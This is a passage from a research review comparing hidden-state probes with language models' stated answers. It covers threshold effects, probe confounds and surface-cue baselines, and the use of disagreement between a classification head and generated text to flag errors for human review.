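Several newer studies report large gaps without settling which diagnosis applies. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, a probe recovered the answer that the evidence supported for at least 97 per cent of 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. The eight models' own answers were right 35 to 52.5 per cent of the time. A misplaced threshold could be the whole explanation for some of the models. The correct answer was "Yes" for 47.5 per cent of the questions, so a model that always said "Yes" would score 47.5 per cent and one that always said "No" would score 52.5. *Causal Tongue-Tie* takes this split to rule out constant answers, but both scores fall within the range it reports.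 The AUROC of the Yes–No margin would show whether a misplaced threshold explains the gap.

Unequal training can also widen the gap. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had to label the capabilities a query requires on three scales. Probes got all three labels right for 94.0 per cent of queries, and the model's text did so for 68.0 per cent. Only the probes were right for 29.6 per cent, and only the text for 3.6 per cent. However, the probes had learned the labelling scheme from a training set, while the model's prompt contained just four examples. This is less of a problem for CLSGen, because both of its outputs are trained on the gold labels.

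Other evidence favours a misaligned output direction. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026), probes at the answer position did much better than the label logits, even when the logits were taken from the position where they did best. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that one direction in a model's hidden states predicts whether a mathematical problem is solvable, and a different one predicts whether the model will state that it is solvable.

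The probe and the text may also reflect different things, since a probe that detects errors in the input almost perfectly may be useless for predicting errors in the output. In the arithmetic problems with planted errors, a probe detected the error with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. When Goel and colleagues used the same probe to predict which errors would make the final answer wrong, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, or about chance.

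Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared four measures of confidence on the same conversations. When the user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer a trivia question again, its stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average. The likelihood of its answer rose by 0.14, and the score from a probe trained to recognise correct first answers rose by 0.15. The model's own estimate that its answer was true hardly changed. The probe's score rose even when the answer stayed wrong, by 0.32 on questions outside its training set, so it seemed to track whichever answer the model kept. The effect also appeared in Llama-3-8B, but Tran could not confirm it on unseen questions for four other models. The probe used hidden states from the answer, whereas CLSGen's head produces its probability before there is an answer to track, which favours it as an independent signal.

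### Could the probe be working out the answer itself?

These studies are also open to the objection that a flexible probe can work out a verdict from raw facts. For example, if the hidden state contains the numbers 327 and 471, a probe could learn to add them.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested this on three-digit additions. In the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, probes recovered the first digit of the correct sum more than 90 per cent of the time, in a dataset where half of the model's answers were wrong. Other probes could read the digits of the two numbers being added with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy by the fifth layer. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have found the sum there too, but they found it only much later in the network. This is good evidence that the probes were not doing the addition, but it is not conclusive,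 because later layers may also store the two numbers in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues claim only that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, the probe trained on the real labels beat one trained on shuffled labels by 30 to 36 percentage points. This shows that the probe did more than memorise arbitrary labels, but it doesn't rule out surface cues, because shuffling breaks the labels' link with the wording as well as the meaning.

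Surface cues are a serious problem when the model writes a long answer. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusions themselves, and compared a hidden-state probe with ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it looked complete. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the simple features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The wrong answers were often fragments, which the text alone was enough to identify. Any comparison between a classification head and a discharge note should include a similar baseline, because the length of the note or a mention of hospice care may predict death quite well.

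Another control uses a second language model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's hidden states or other models' hidden states. If the other models' states work equally well, the classifier has probably picked up something about the question, such as its difficulty, rather than information specific to the model that answered.

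It is also unclear how far the results carry over to ordinary text. Servedio et al. (2025) criticised earlier studies of truthfulness for relying on unrealistic synthetic datasets, and the logic and maze questions are synthetic too.

### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between the head and the text is useful for finding errors even when its cause is unknown. With two classes, exactly one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree.

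The 4-billion model in the logic test shows how much this can catch. It answered 82 of the 1,200 questions incorrectly, and the probe was right on 52 of those. Since the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0 per cent, the remaining counts follow:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | 1,088 | 52 |
| **Probe wrong** | 30 | 30 |

The probability and the stated label disagreed on 82 questions, 7 per cent of the total. A person who reviewed only these would find 52 of the model's 82 errors. The model was wrong on 63 per cent of the questions where they disagreed and on less than 3 per cent of the others.

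Whether software should act on a flag by itself is less clear. Sun and colleagues flagged a step in a word problem when their probe for the model's answer disagreed with their probe for the correct answer, then asked the model to redo the step. This corrected up to 11 per cent of the wrong steps and made none of the right ones wrong. In the problems with planted errors, however, having the model redo the previous step made right answers wrong nearly as often as it corrected wrong ones. Sending flagged cases to a person avoids this risk.

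No review of disagreements can find the errors that both outputs share. If the text is wrong in a share *e*₁ of cases, the head in a share *e*₂ and both in a share *s*, then

disagreement = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*s*,  text errors caught = *e*₁ − *s*

For CLSGen's 30-day task, the reconstructed counts suggest that the head and the text disagreed on 56 patients. At a threshold of 0.5, the head missed 224 deaths. The text predicted death for only 34 of the patients the head had not flagged, so reviewing the disagreements could reveal at most 34 of the missed deaths.

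Some shared errors may be hard to detect from any internal signal. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind of false answer whose hidden states largely overlap with those of true answers, so standard detectors miss it.

If two outputs always agree, *s* equals *e*₁ and the check catches no errors, however many there are. More consistent models can even make more errors. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured whether 10 leading models applied a concept the same way when writing an answer and when later judging it. The more consistent models were more prone to a set of physician-validated clinical mistakes, even after allowing for benchmark performance. This is a correlation across only ten models, so it doesn't prove that consistency causes mistakes.

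Builders who train for agreement should therefore check how accuracy changes. Agreement rises by the same amount whether the wrong output changes to match the right one or the right one changes to match the wrong one. Both happened in Cahlik and colleagues' decision-tree task, where shared reasoning made the answers more accurate and the explanations less accurate. About a fifth of the answers were still wrong, and checking for disagreement would have caught almost none of them.
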